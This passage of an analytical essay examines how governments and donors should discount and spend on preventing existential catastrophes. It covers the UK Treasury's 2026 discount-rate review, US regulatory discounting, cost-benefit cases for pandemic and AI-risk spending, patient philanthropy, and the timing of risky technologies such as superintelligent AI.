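People who reject pure time preference can still discount for the chance that nobody will be alive to receive a benefit. A bridge is worth nothing if everyone who might cross it has died, so it makes sense to multiply its benefits in each year by the probability that people survive until then.

If the whole 1% allowance were a yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century (0.99^100). Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century equals about 0.18% a year. The Stern Review used 0.1% a year, which gives about a 90% chance of surviving the century.

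The Treasury's 1% allowance covered much more than extinction, so it can't be read as an official estimate of extinction risk. In its guidance, the Treasury gave the example of disruption from natural disasters unconnected with the project, and included a small premium because most public projects bring their largest benefits when incomes are high. It also warned that catastrophic risk can differ significantly between countries, which would make little sense if the term meant human extinction. Freeman and Groom say the allowance combines existential risk, mortality risk and the risk of obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities".

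A fixed allowance for catastrophic risk in the discount rate, whatever exactly it covers, is ill suited to valuing the prevention of catastrophe. An official assessing a bridge can treat the risk of extinction as given, but a programme against engineered pandemics is meant to reduce that risk. Suppose extinction risk is 1% a year, so that humanity can expect 99 more years, and a programme permanently cuts the risk to 0.9%. Humanity can then expect 110 years. An official who discounts at 1% both with and without the programme will miss this gain of 11 years, because it comes entirely from the lower risk.

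The allowance can even misdirect spending. The terms of reference for the review note that a high L implies that society should consume more in the near term, because of the shocks ahead. That advice is reasonable for a danger that nobody can affect, but for a preventable one it would mean spending less on protection as the danger grew.

Some discounting for catastrophe is still correct because, as in Thorstad's models, later dangers reduce the value of surviving a present one. An official should count those later risks as they are, and compare survival with and without the programme only for the risk it would reduce.

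### Why uncertainty makes the rate fall

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over the next century, or what return investments will earn. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower discount rate for the distant future than for the near future.

Suppose the right discount rate is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit of £1,000 in 100 years is then worth either £370 or about £8 today, and the average is £189. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only £52. The single rate that gives £189 is about 1.7%, and over longer periods the equivalent rate falls towards 1%. This happens because, after a century, almost all of the average comes from the 1% case. Uncertainty about extinction risk raises the odds of long survival for the same reason.

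The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that a similar calculation seems to prove the opposite, that the rate should rise over time. If someone invests £1 for 100 years, it grows to £2.70 at 1% or about £131 at 5%. The average is £67, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3%, and the rate is higher for longer investments. In 2010, Gollier and Weitzman showed that both approaches support a rate that declines towards its lowest possible value, once the calculation allows for how people adjust their consumption to the return they face.

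The decline depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If the rate were 1% in some years and 5% in others at random, high and low years would largely cancel out over a century. Freeman and Groom tested this with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found too little persistence and variance for the standard model to produce a substantial decline. They found one only when they allowed for the possibility of a lasting slowdown in economic growth. They estimate that the rate then falls by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and little after that. The old schedule, which relied on historical American interest rates, fell by a full point.

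A declining schedule also creates a problem for plans that several generations have to carry out. Officials count years from the date of each appraisal, so the rate applied to a distant year rises as that year gets closer. Under the old schedule, an official in 2026 would expect the government of 2076 to value a £1,000 billion loss in 2151 at £139 billion. But an official using the same schedule in 2076 would start again at 3.5% and value the loss at £94 billion. A safeguard that prevented the loss and cost £120 billion in 2076 would therefore pass the 2026 appraisal but fail the 2076 one. New information about growth could justify such a reversal, but here it happens only because the second official counts from a later date.

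### The 2026 review

The review began with complaints about regional investment and had little to do with human survival. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) describes long-standing claims that the manual held back public investment outside London and the south-east. Critics also said the discount rate was unfair to large schemes whose benefits arrive late. The Treasury asked Freeman and Groom to examine the rate, and they published their findings on 30 June 2026.

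They recommended a starting rate of 3%. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, since the old 2% reflected growth from 1949 to 1999, and raised μ to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5 percentage points for rare economic disasters, such as very deep recessions, because people who might become much poorer have a reason to save. With δ still at 0.5%, this gives 1.875%. They rounded it to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and international guidance, then added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical public project.

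Freeman and Groom justified the additional 1% differently from the old catastrophe allowance, though the two look alike. It reflects the fact that most projects yield the most when people are already well off and need the benefits less. The possibility of disaster now lowers the rate instead of raising it. The risk of extinction is a reason to raise the rate for ordinary projects, because nobody would be left to enjoy their benefits. But people who survive a global catastrophe would be poor and in great need, which is a reason to value help for them more highly and so to use a lower rate.

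Freeman and Groom proposed a special "social insurance" rate, starting at 1.5%, for projects that protect society against severe shocks. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Departments would need the Treasury's agreement to use the rate. The table compares these proposals with the old rules.

| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Value today of a £1,000 billion loss in year 125 |
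|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard rate | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £27 billion |
| Old rate without pure time preference | 3.0% | 2.57% | 2.14% | £46 billion |
| Old health rate | 1.5% | 1.29% | 1.07% | £211 billion |
| Freeman and Groom, standard | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £45 billion |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £281 billion |

The social insurance rate would give the loss in year 125 about ten times the weight it had under the old standard rate, which could change decisions about pandemic defences. The rate is less suited to extinction, because it is justified by the assumption that the beneficiaries will be poor when the help arrives. People saved from extinction might be as rich as they would have been without the threat. Freeman and Groom want officials to analyse welfare effects directly for the largest projects, which would seem to include preventing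 extinction.

They recommend the same direct analysis for effects beyond 125 years, so that effects from year 126 onward would no longer automatically count as zero. They rejected a longer schedule because small errors in the rate matter too much over such long periods. For example, a constant rate of 2.5% gives a loss 500 years away about eleven times as much weight as a constant rate of 3%.

Other recommendations could make later people's interests less visible. Freeman and Groom would drop the second calculation, which leaves out pure time preference, so that each project has a single present value. Officials would show the undiscounted costs and benefits over time and discuss fairness separately. Ministers would see more of the distant future, but they would have no alternative total to compare with the official one. Freeman and Groom would also drop the separate discount rate for health.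 Officials would convert health effects into money, using a value that rises over time, and discount them like everything else. If that value rose by about 2% a year, the result would be close to that of the old health rate.

The Treasury at first promised only to consider the findings. On 4 September 2026 it announced a cut in the rate to 3%, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and said it wanted a "fairer hearing" for transport, housing and social infrastructure. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the October Budget. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years. The cut raises the weight of a benefit in year 30 by about 16%, so it helps projects such as railways and hospitals much more than it helps people in the 23rd century.

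### The United States

American guidance has changed more abruptly. In 2003, Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide for federal agencies on analysing regulations, set discount rates of 3% and 7%. The higher rate represented the return on private investment. Agencies could add a calculation at a lower rate if a rule had important effects on later generations. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with one of 2%, and lower rates for the distant future.

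A loss of $1,000 billion in 125 years counts as $84 billion today at a constant discount rate of 2%, $25 billion at 3%, and about $0.2 billion at 7%. The loss counts about 400 times as much at 2% as at 7%, a far bigger difference than any of the British reforms made.

On 31 January 2025, less than fifteen months after the budget office adopted the 2% rate, President Trump ordered it to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version, with its rates of 3% and 7%.

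## Whether present people's interests are reason enough

A discount rate of 7% reduces a loss 125 years away to almost nothing, but it only halves a loss ten years away. A global catastrophe in the next decade would kill people who can vote now. If preventing it is worth the cost for their sake alone, governments may not need to consider future people at all.

### The obligation to long-term governance

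Düvel and Schmidt start instead from people who cannot vote. Their argument for a duty of long-term governance has five premises. The first is that people without a vote have basic rights that matter now. Living children are enough to make this true, whatever one thinks about the rights of people who do not exist yet. The second is that long-term problems threaten those rights. This premise covers only basic rights such as life, health and subsistence, so Düvel and Schmidt set aside a decline in scientific literacy, which might also take decades to reverse but need not threaten anyone's basic rights.

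The fourth premise is that long-term governance is feasible and proportionate. To be feasible, it needs technology, resources, and enough voters who support or at least tolerate the policy. To be proportionate, its benefits must outweigh its burdens, though not as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Düvel and Schmidt hold that many people today would have to accept considerable economic losses to protect the basic rights of a smaller number of future people. Only a few considerations, such as present people's own basic rights, could excuse them. The fifth premise, that the other four together create an obligation, assumes that respecting a right includes protecting it, even from natural threats.

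The third premise is that in some cases only long-term governance can protect the rights. Without this premise, there would be a duty to protect later people but no reason to start early or to keep going for decades. Düvel and Schmidt think the premise holds for climate change, biodiversity loss and antibiotic resistance. It fails in their asteroid example, where deflection is extremely expensive but takes little preparation, and preparing far in advance might not work anyway. The people alive when the asteroid approached could deal with it. Earlier generations might still have a duty to help, but not because they were the only ones who could.

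For existential risks, whether the premise holds depends on how long a defence takes to build and how much warning later people will have. If a country can build vaccine plants and stockpile protective equipment within ten years, people in the 2080s can prepare for the pandemics of the 2090s. But people alive now may have to begin a defence that takes sixty years.

Only present people can prevent a catastrophe this decade, but they would also be protecting themselves. Extinction this decade would leave no future people whose rights it could violate, so the argument would have to rely on the rights of present people. Düvel and Schmidt accept that many long-term problems already give present people reasons of their own to act.

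### A programme for people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five-ninths. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

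Their programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, AI safety research and arms control. The listed costs total $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the programme would cut the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

That would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, it saves 181,500 lives in expectation.

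US agencies value lives by what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, or by how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. The US Department of Transportation uses about $7 million as its lowest figure, and at that price those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% reduces the benefits to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

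About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes the test without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born.

### Which assumptions matter most

The discount rate matters much less here than it did for a loss in year 125. Lowering it from 7% to 3% raises the benefit from $646 billion to about $945 billion. The assumed cut in risk matters far more than the discount rate. The table shows what the programme would be worth with different cuts, first on the cautious assumptions above and then with the higher value of life and lower discount rate that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable. The programme costs $400 billion in every case.

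| Cut in ten-year risk | Value at $7 million a life, discounted at 7% | Value at $11.8 million a life, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $3,230 billion | $8,050 billion |
| 0.1 points | $646 billion | $1,610 billion |
| 0.01 points | $65 billion | $161 billion |

If the cut in risk is ten times smaller than the 0.1 points Shulman and Thornley assume, the programme costs more than it is worth on both sets of assumptions. On the cautious set, it breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is the best estimate, but they do not defend 0.1 or 0.5 in detail. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our uncertainty about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what a cut of 0.1 points means, but it is not evidence that the programme would achieve one.

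The figure also depends on how large the risk is to begin with. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes only about 5% of a 1.85% risk. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the programme would have to remove more than half of the risk to save the same number of lives.

The result also depends on the value placed on life. At $100,000 for each year of life in good health, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the $50,000 that American medical researchers often cite, the programme as a whole fails the cost-benefit test, although Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would pass.

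Almost 94% of the listed cost is for preventing pandemics, and that spending has a separate justification. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the yearly risk by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. This argument doesn't rely on forecasting an unprecedented disaster, though it still needs evidence that the measures could cut the risk by a fifth.

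The work on AI and nuclear weapons would cost up to $20 billion over the decade. On the cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by only 0.003 percentage points, or about one in 32,000. So a critic who thinks 0.1 percentage points is too optimistic has a good objection to the whole package but a much weaker one to its cheapest parts. This calculation assumes that the work does more good than harm, and Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures.

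Ord raised a related problem in comments on a draft of the chapter. If the package only just passes on average, some of its parts probably fail, so a government that followed the test would fund only part of it. He also pointed out that the result does not carry over to smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and by his rough figures its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so the same programme would be worth about one twenty-fifth as much to Britain.

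Thornley replied that the main calculation was deliberately cautious and that countries could share the costs. Ord answered that agreements to share costs are notoriously hard to reach, even when they benefit everyone. Thornley's counterexample is the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the protocol was worth adopting for the United States even if no other country did. A country as small as Britain could not count on the same advantage for a programme this expensive.

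Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI with a different method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. In his model, a person chooses how much income to spend on reducing a one-time 1% risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If a life is valued at $10 million, purely selfish people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade.

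That is a very large amount, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including risks between zero and 2%. On average, selfish people should spend 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs they should spend nothing, typically because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Present people's interests can therefore justify a very large budget or none, depending on quantities that nobody can measure well.

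### What a democracy would accept

Longtermists commonly argue that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots". A government that followed it would spend more on preventing catastrophes, but it would also demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that are only slightly dangerous, or build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, parks and many kinds of medical care.

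They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it in place. They propose that governments instead fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a standard cost-benefit test. Under this proposal, governments would also fund "pure longtermist goods", which do little for living people but improve humanity's long-term prospects, only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

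Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges, large shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges. The US Department of Justice set some precedent for counting moral commitments in this way when it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

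Longtermists would be free to persuade people to pay more. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. It rose to 77% when the researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But these answers do not show how much anyone would pay to prevent extinction, because respondents did not have to pay anything.

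Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit to not lobbying for more once governments have reached this limit. They think longtermists owe this to their fellow citizens. It would also reassure people who might otherwise shut longtermists out of politics for fear of what they would do with power.

Shulman and Thornley claim that this compromise would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy with no such limit. If they are right, longtermists could accept it more easily. They argue that the most effective measures already pass the cost-benefit test, and that each further measure reduces risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is then 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point,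 but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point more.

Jones's results partly support them. In his main case, the amount that selfish people should spend removes about two-thirds of the risk that money can remove. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the best amount to spend rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, but the share of removable risk eliminated rises only to 87%. In the simulations, the same concern cuts the share of runs in which people should spend nothing from 33% to 15%. It therefore makes the most difference when the risk is too small, or too hard to reduce, for selfish people to spend anything on it.

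Diminishing returns within one decade do not imply diminishing returns for the future as a whole. Permanent measures may well be unrealistic, as Thorstad argues, but if both measures in the pathogen example lasted for ever and the pathogen were the only danger, the first would raise the expected length of the future from 99 decades to 199, and the second would raise it to 399. The second would add twice as much as the first, even though it removes half as many percentage points of risk.

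Ord argues that believing people matter equally whenever they live does not commit anyone to vast sacrifices, any more than believing they matter equally wherever they are born. A moral theory can limit what a government may demand of its citizens. People may also have reasons to prevent extinction that do not involve adding up future lives, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. Ord proposes that the world spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and perhaps eventually 1% of gross world product. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost less than 0.2% of American GDP a year.

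Ord also objects to the word "unacceptable". Voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and the most admired leaders have sometimes moved ahead of public opinion, as in the ending of slavery. Ord accepts that a government that asked for too much would lose support and achieve less, but he would call its policy infeasible rather than undemocratic. He gives the example of a $10 million safety measure that saves a tenth of a life in expectation, which would fail a cost-benefit test but would not be undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and called policies undemocratic only if they cost more than citizens are willing to pay by both a large factor and a large sum.

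Thornley's better reply is that a government can use cost-benefit analysis, but not moderate longtermist arguments, to work out how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. But a fixed budget such as Ord's 1% would also limit spending, since officials could fund the most effective measures first and stop when the money ran out. Ord's objections therefore count against the claim that concern for future people leads to extreme policies, but they leave open how large the budget should be.

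### What present interests leave out

A cost-benefit test based on present interests gives little weight to recovery after a collapse. It treats a war that kills 99% of Americans as 99% as bad as one that kills them all. This leaves little difference between near-total and total loss of life, which Parfit considered a greater difference than the one between peace and near-total loss. Refuges do badly on the test because they would save at most a small share of the people alive today. The test also changes which dangers take priority. Ord put the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. A government that wanted to save living people would therefore give nuclear war a higher priority than one that cared mainly about humanity's survival.

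Present people's interests give almost no reason to reduce risks that fall after their lifetimes. Present Americans get 80% of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation because the catastrophe would strike in 2035. If it struck in 2135, they would get almost none, whatever the discount rate. The people alive in 2135 would have their own reasons to prevent it, so this gap matters only if it would be too late for them to do so, as the third premise of Düvel and Schmidt's argument requires.

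Present interests also give people little reason to make safeguards last. A measure that works for 500 years is worth hardly more to someone alive now than one that works for 80, so a government that served only living people would pay very little extra for the longer one. Each generation would have a reason to renew protections against the dangers it expected to face, but it could let other protections lapse. It might not maintain the knowledge and skilled staff needed against a threat that seemed a century away, even if later people would need decades to replace them.

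Even when safety is in everyone's interest, few people gain enough from it personally to campaign for it. Shulman and Thornley expect longtermists to take on much of that work, so their case for ignoring future people may depend in practice on campaigners who care about future people.

Present people's interests can even favour taking a larger existential risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only existing people and compares never building superintelligent AI with launching it immediately. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. Launching then increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

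Bostrom does not recommend a policy on this basis, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He also points out that present people's interests conflict. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting for the technology to become safer.

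## Acting now, saving for later and postponing irreversible choices

Patience can mean waiting for a dangerous technology to become safer, saving money for later dangers, or postponing choices that nobody could undo. These decisions are largely independent. For example, someone who wants to delay advanced AI may have good reason to spend all their money this year on campaigning for the delay.

### Saving for later dangers

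In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues that donors should consider investing their money for longer than a human lifetime. Suppose that, as people get richer, it costs 4% more each year to do someone the same amount of good. People who cared equally about this year and next would lend at 4% interest. Most people want good things sooner, so they demand more, perhaps 6%. A donor with no pure time preference can earn the 6% while the cost of doing good rises by only 4%. After a century, the money does nearly seven times as much good as it would today.

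Land prices reflect the same impatience. In Trammell's example, a 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright. Someone who buys the land and leases it out for a century therefore gets all later use of it for about a tenth of the purchase price.

Trammell also expects later donors to know more, and he doubts that now is the best time to spend. Even when COVID-19 struck, he advised patient donors to wait. He reasoned that most of the damage would fall within a few years, so governments and impatient donors had enough reason to pay for the response. He thinks patient donors should wait until they are richer or until a crisis has unusually long-lasting effects. No effects last longer than those of an existential catastrophe, so by this test preventing one is among the better reasons to spend early.

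The case for saving is stronger when there are other funders. In the simplest settings of *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient funders spend nothing later. For example, a patient donor could leave vaccines to governments and save for dangers that governments will neglect. But this division of labour fails if the impatient funders don't do their share, and Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little even by their own cost-benefit tests.

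### A rule for spending on survival

Money saved to prevent extinction is useless if extinction comes first. This suggests a simple rule of saving only when the rate of return is higher than the yearly chance of extinction, and otherwise spending now.

Suppose the risk of extinction is δ a year, and spending x lowers it permanently to δ/(1 + x), where one unit of x is enough to halve the original risk. Humanity can then expect to last about (1 + x)/δ years, so each unit of spending adds 1/δ years. If the donor waits t years at a return of r, the money grows by a factor of (1 + r)^t, but the chance that anyone is left to protect is only (1 − δ)^t. Waiting pays if

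(1 + r)^t × (1 − δ)^t > 1,

which, for small rates, means that r is greater than δ.

If the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year, slightly above Ord's estimate for all existential risk, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the century. Money invested at a 5% annual return grows to about 131 times its original value in that time. On average, then, saving the money for a century does more than 100 times as much good as spending it now.

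An advantage this large depends on the strong assumptions that the risk stays constant, that safety will cost the same in a century, that its effects are permanent and that nobody else pays for it. If instead a donor has $1 billion, halving today's risk would cost $100 billion, and the rest of the world will spend $10 trillion on safety a century from now, the return needed to justify waiting rises from 0.2% to 3.1%. Later funders would provide most of the protection, so the donor's money would be more useful in helping humanity survive until they start.

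The assumption of constant risk matters most. If most of the danger falls within the next ten years, money spent in the eleventh year cannot reduce that danger, however much interest it has earned.

### Whether a fund can wait

The fund also has to last. Governments may seize it, wars or financial crashes may destroy it, and later trustees may use it for their own purposes. If these dangers add up to 2% a year, the fund has a 13% chance of remaining intact for a century. With a 5% return and the same extinction risk as before, saving still does about 14 times as much good on average as spending now, but most funds would achieve nothing. Spreading the money across countries would protect it better against a single hostile government than against a world war.

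The historical record of long-term funds is hard to interpret. Wiblin and colleagues point to ScotsCare, a London charity that celebrated its 400th anniversary in 2011, and to the Islamic charitable endowments known as waqfs. But we cannot infer from survivors like ScotsCare how many similar funds failed. Failures are also weak evidence if the founders never meant their funds to be permanent. And a fund can do harm by following its founder's wishes, as the exclusions in the original terms of the Rhodes Scholarships show.

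The yearly risk of expropriation probably rises as a fund grows, and the 2% figure above does not account for this. A fund that outgrows the world economy by two percentage points a year for 200 years increases its share of the world's wealth about 52-fold. Voters would have good reason to tax or break up a private fund that large, whatever its purpose. Some governments already require foundations to pay out a minimum share of their money, and Trammell's 2021 paper discusses the debate over those rules.

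Critics of patient philanthropy also argue that recipients could invest the money themselves if they wanted to wait. Trammell's argument implies that recipients give too little weight to their own descendants, so a donor who cares about both should be more patient than the recipients. This reasoning is paternalistic when the gift is cash for poor families. The critics' objection is weaker against saving money to protect people from extinction, because no family can buy that protection for itself.

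Another objection to saving is that the cost of doing good may rise faster than investments grow. At a 7% annual return, $10 billion grows to almost $8.7 trillion in a century. If it costs $5,500 to save a life now, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million people today. If poor countries become rich and the cost rises to $7.5 million, the $8.7 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. Nobody knows how fast the cost of reducing existential risk will rise, but it could rise quickly if early research is cheap and the easiest safeguards come first.

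### Delaying dangerous technology

Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays in technological progress can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. Every century in which humanity fails to settle other star systems wastes energy that could have supported an enormous number of lives, which can make faster progress seem urgent. But if the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk reduces the expected value of the future as much as a delay of ten million years. Ord puts the loss from galaxies moving out of reach at about one part in five billion for each year of delay.

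However, people remain exposed to existing dangers while they wait. If existential risk is 0.1% a year, the expected loss from that risk over a year of waiting is five million times the loss from galaxies becoming unreachable.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner build their case for faster growth on this exposure. They call a danger "state risk" if it comes from having a technology, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons. If the yearly risk at technology level A is δ(A), the total risk over all time is

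X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The chance of surviving for good is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves X.

Suppose humanity faces an existential risk of 0.2% a year for 50 years, then 0.4% a year for another 50, and is safe after that. Its chance of surviving both stages is 74%. If it passed through each stage in half the time, at the same annual risks, the more dangerous stage would begin 25 years sooner, but its chance of survival would rise to 86%.

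None of this helps unless a safe level of technology lies ahead. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, growing wealth leads to such a level only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer. The μ in the Ramsey rule, which measures how fast it falls, must be greater than 1. At exactly 1, the risk keeps falling, but its sum over time still grows without limit. Freeman and Groom's value of 1.25 narrowly meets the condition μ > 1, but the British Treasury's old value of 1 does not.

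The gains from speed are modest in their own simulation, which uses a value of 1.5 and a current risk of about 0.1% a year. In it, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that by only 0.7 percentage points. The leap would do more harm than good if it carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%.

A "transition risk" is a one-off danger that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. The effect of speed depends heavily on the kind of danger and on how safety improves. The table leaves out policy changes made in response to faster growth.

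| Source of danger | Technology advances twice as fast | Technology stops for good |
|---|---|---|
| Existing technology, with safety ahead | Total risk halves | Catastrophe is certain in the end |
| A fixed risk from each new experiment | Total risk stays the same | No further risk |
| Experiments whose yearly risk rises with the square of the speed | Total risk doubles | No further risk |
| Existing technology, with safety measures that improve only with time | Total risk can rise without limit | Risk falls as the measures improve |

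The last row matters most for policy. If vaccines and pathogen detection advance along with the ability to engineer pathogens, speeding everything up can shorten the dangerous period. But if safety depends on treaties, trust between rivals or long trials, which take years however fast laboratories work, speeding up research leaves less time for them.

Good policy makes faster growth safer in more cases. For example, monitoring wastewater can protect people from many biological experiments at once. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on good policy, and a commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubts that wealth will produce it. Even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds, contrary to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that faster growth makes extinction more likely in a world run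 by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce the risk.

The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper allows that there may be a limit to how fast technology can safely advance. *Strategy* (2026), an article in the business publication 2PM, quotes this version to argue that pausing only prolongs exposure to danger. That goes too far, because the paper's results concern technology as a whole. A government can slow one dangerous technology while medicine and pathogen detection continue to advance, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

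### How long to delay a single launch

The best delay for a single dangerous launch depends on how fast safety improves. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly background risk.

Suppose launching superintelligent AI today has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that chance falls by a tenth each year. Other dangers carry a 0.2% extinction risk each year until a successful launch removes them. Humanity is most likely to survive if it waits about 22 years to launch, which raises its chance of survival from 80% to about 94%.

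If only existing people count, the best delay is about eight months. That maximises their life expectancy on Bostrom's figures of 40 more years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many of them would die of ordinary causes first. Concern for future generations favours a delay more than thirty times as long.

Bostrom finds that an early launch of advanced AI is favoured when progress on safety is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, because waiting adds little safety. Under many assumptions, he recommends quickly developing the ability to build such AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. *Full speed ahead* criticises his paper as an argument for AI accelerationism. In an online reply to readers, Bostrom said that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing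 people.

### The long reflection

Some choices are dangerous even if the technology used to carry them out works perfectly. A society could use safe AI to enforce one moral code permanently, and later discover that the code was wrong. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security and then take time to work out what kind of future would be best, before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the long reflection.

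The case for postponing irreversible choices is that delay would lose far less of humanity's potential than a mistake could. By Ord's figure for receding galaxies, a thousand years of reflection would lose about one part in five million of that potential. Raising the chance of choosing well by even one percentage point would be worth far more. But humanity would need to reduce existential risk first. Even at a risk of one in 100,000 per century, which is Ord's risk budget spread evenly over a million years, the expected loss over those thousand years would be about 500 times the loss from receding galaxies. At today's estimated risk, humanity probably would not survive the thousand years.

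A long reflection may also be unstable. Any country or company that stopped reflecting and settled other planets, or built AI systems loyal to its own values, could gain an advantage that the others might never overcome. Even those who wanted to wait would have reason to act first if they expected a rival not to wait. Preventing this for centuries would take an authority able to stop irreversible projects anywhere, and such an authority could become a permanent tyranny.

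Reflection might not lead people to better values either. They could settle on the view with the most persuasive advocates, or the one whose followers have the most children. Ord thinks a culture of rigorous debate gives true ideas a better chance of spreading, and people can work on building one now without restricting anyone.

A narrower version would need much less control. Countries could agree to postpone a short list of steps, such as giving an AI system permanent political authority, while science, trade and ordinary politics continued. This would still require inspections, and governments would disagree about which steps are irreversible.

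### Whether this is an unusually influential time

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", because discoveries have given people unprecedented power to change the world and themselves. He expected the decisive period to last a few centuries. If he was right, now is a better time to act than to save for later.

The philosopher William MacAskill questioned whether this century is the most influential in a 2019 essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. Raising that to even odds would take evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely if ours is the most influential century as if it isn't. People in many earlier periods also thought that their own time was decisive. Trammell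 is similarly suspicious that so many donors working on poverty, animal welfare and existential risk conclude that their best opportunity is now, even though their reasons for urgency differ.

Giving every century the same starting probability of being unusually influential is questionable, because a generation can prevent all later ones from existing but not earlier ones. The first people to build world-ending weapons are therefore more likely than most to have that influence.

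MacAskill later put more weight on the present's unusual features. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argued that today's rapid growth cannot last for long on a historical scale, because growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply the economy by about 10^86. Such fast change is therefore rare, and decisions made during it may have unusually lasting effects. This argument supports the view that the present is unusually influential, but it does not show that it is the most influential time ever.

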